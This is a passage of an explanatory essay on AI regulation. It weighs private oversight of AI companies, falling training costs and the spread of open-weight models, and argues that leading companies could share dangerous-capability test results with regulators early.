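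Letting companies choose among overseers could reproduce the problem in shipping, where some owners look for the most lenient country to register their ships. Ball recognises the risk of a "race to the bottom" and proposes safeguards. Still, to notice when a private body had become too lenient, the government would need some of the expertise that the plan was supposed to make unnecessary. It can therefore delegate many inspections, but must be able to repeat a few itself.

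The spread of capable open models undermines the assumption that there will be only a few actors. Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls tenfold every two years. A model that costs $1 billion today would therefore cost $100 million in two years at the slower rate and $10 million at the faster one. Hundreds of companies could afford $10 million, but many of them could not afford a large safety programme.

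A company speeds this up when it publishes its model's weights, because others can then use the model without paying to train it. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the additional risks, but that this could change.

The answers to the five tests can therefore change as a capability gets older. At first only a few rich companies have it, and a regulator can visit all of them. If open models keep following six to seven months behind, as Epoch AI found for cyber capabilities, people whom no regulator can identify will soon have it too. Strict rules for the leading companies would still prevent accidents inside them and delay misuse by others. If those companies had to share their dangerous-capability tests and incident findings with the regulator early, it could make better use of the delay by testing the open models that followed and warning the hospitals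 and power companies most at risk.
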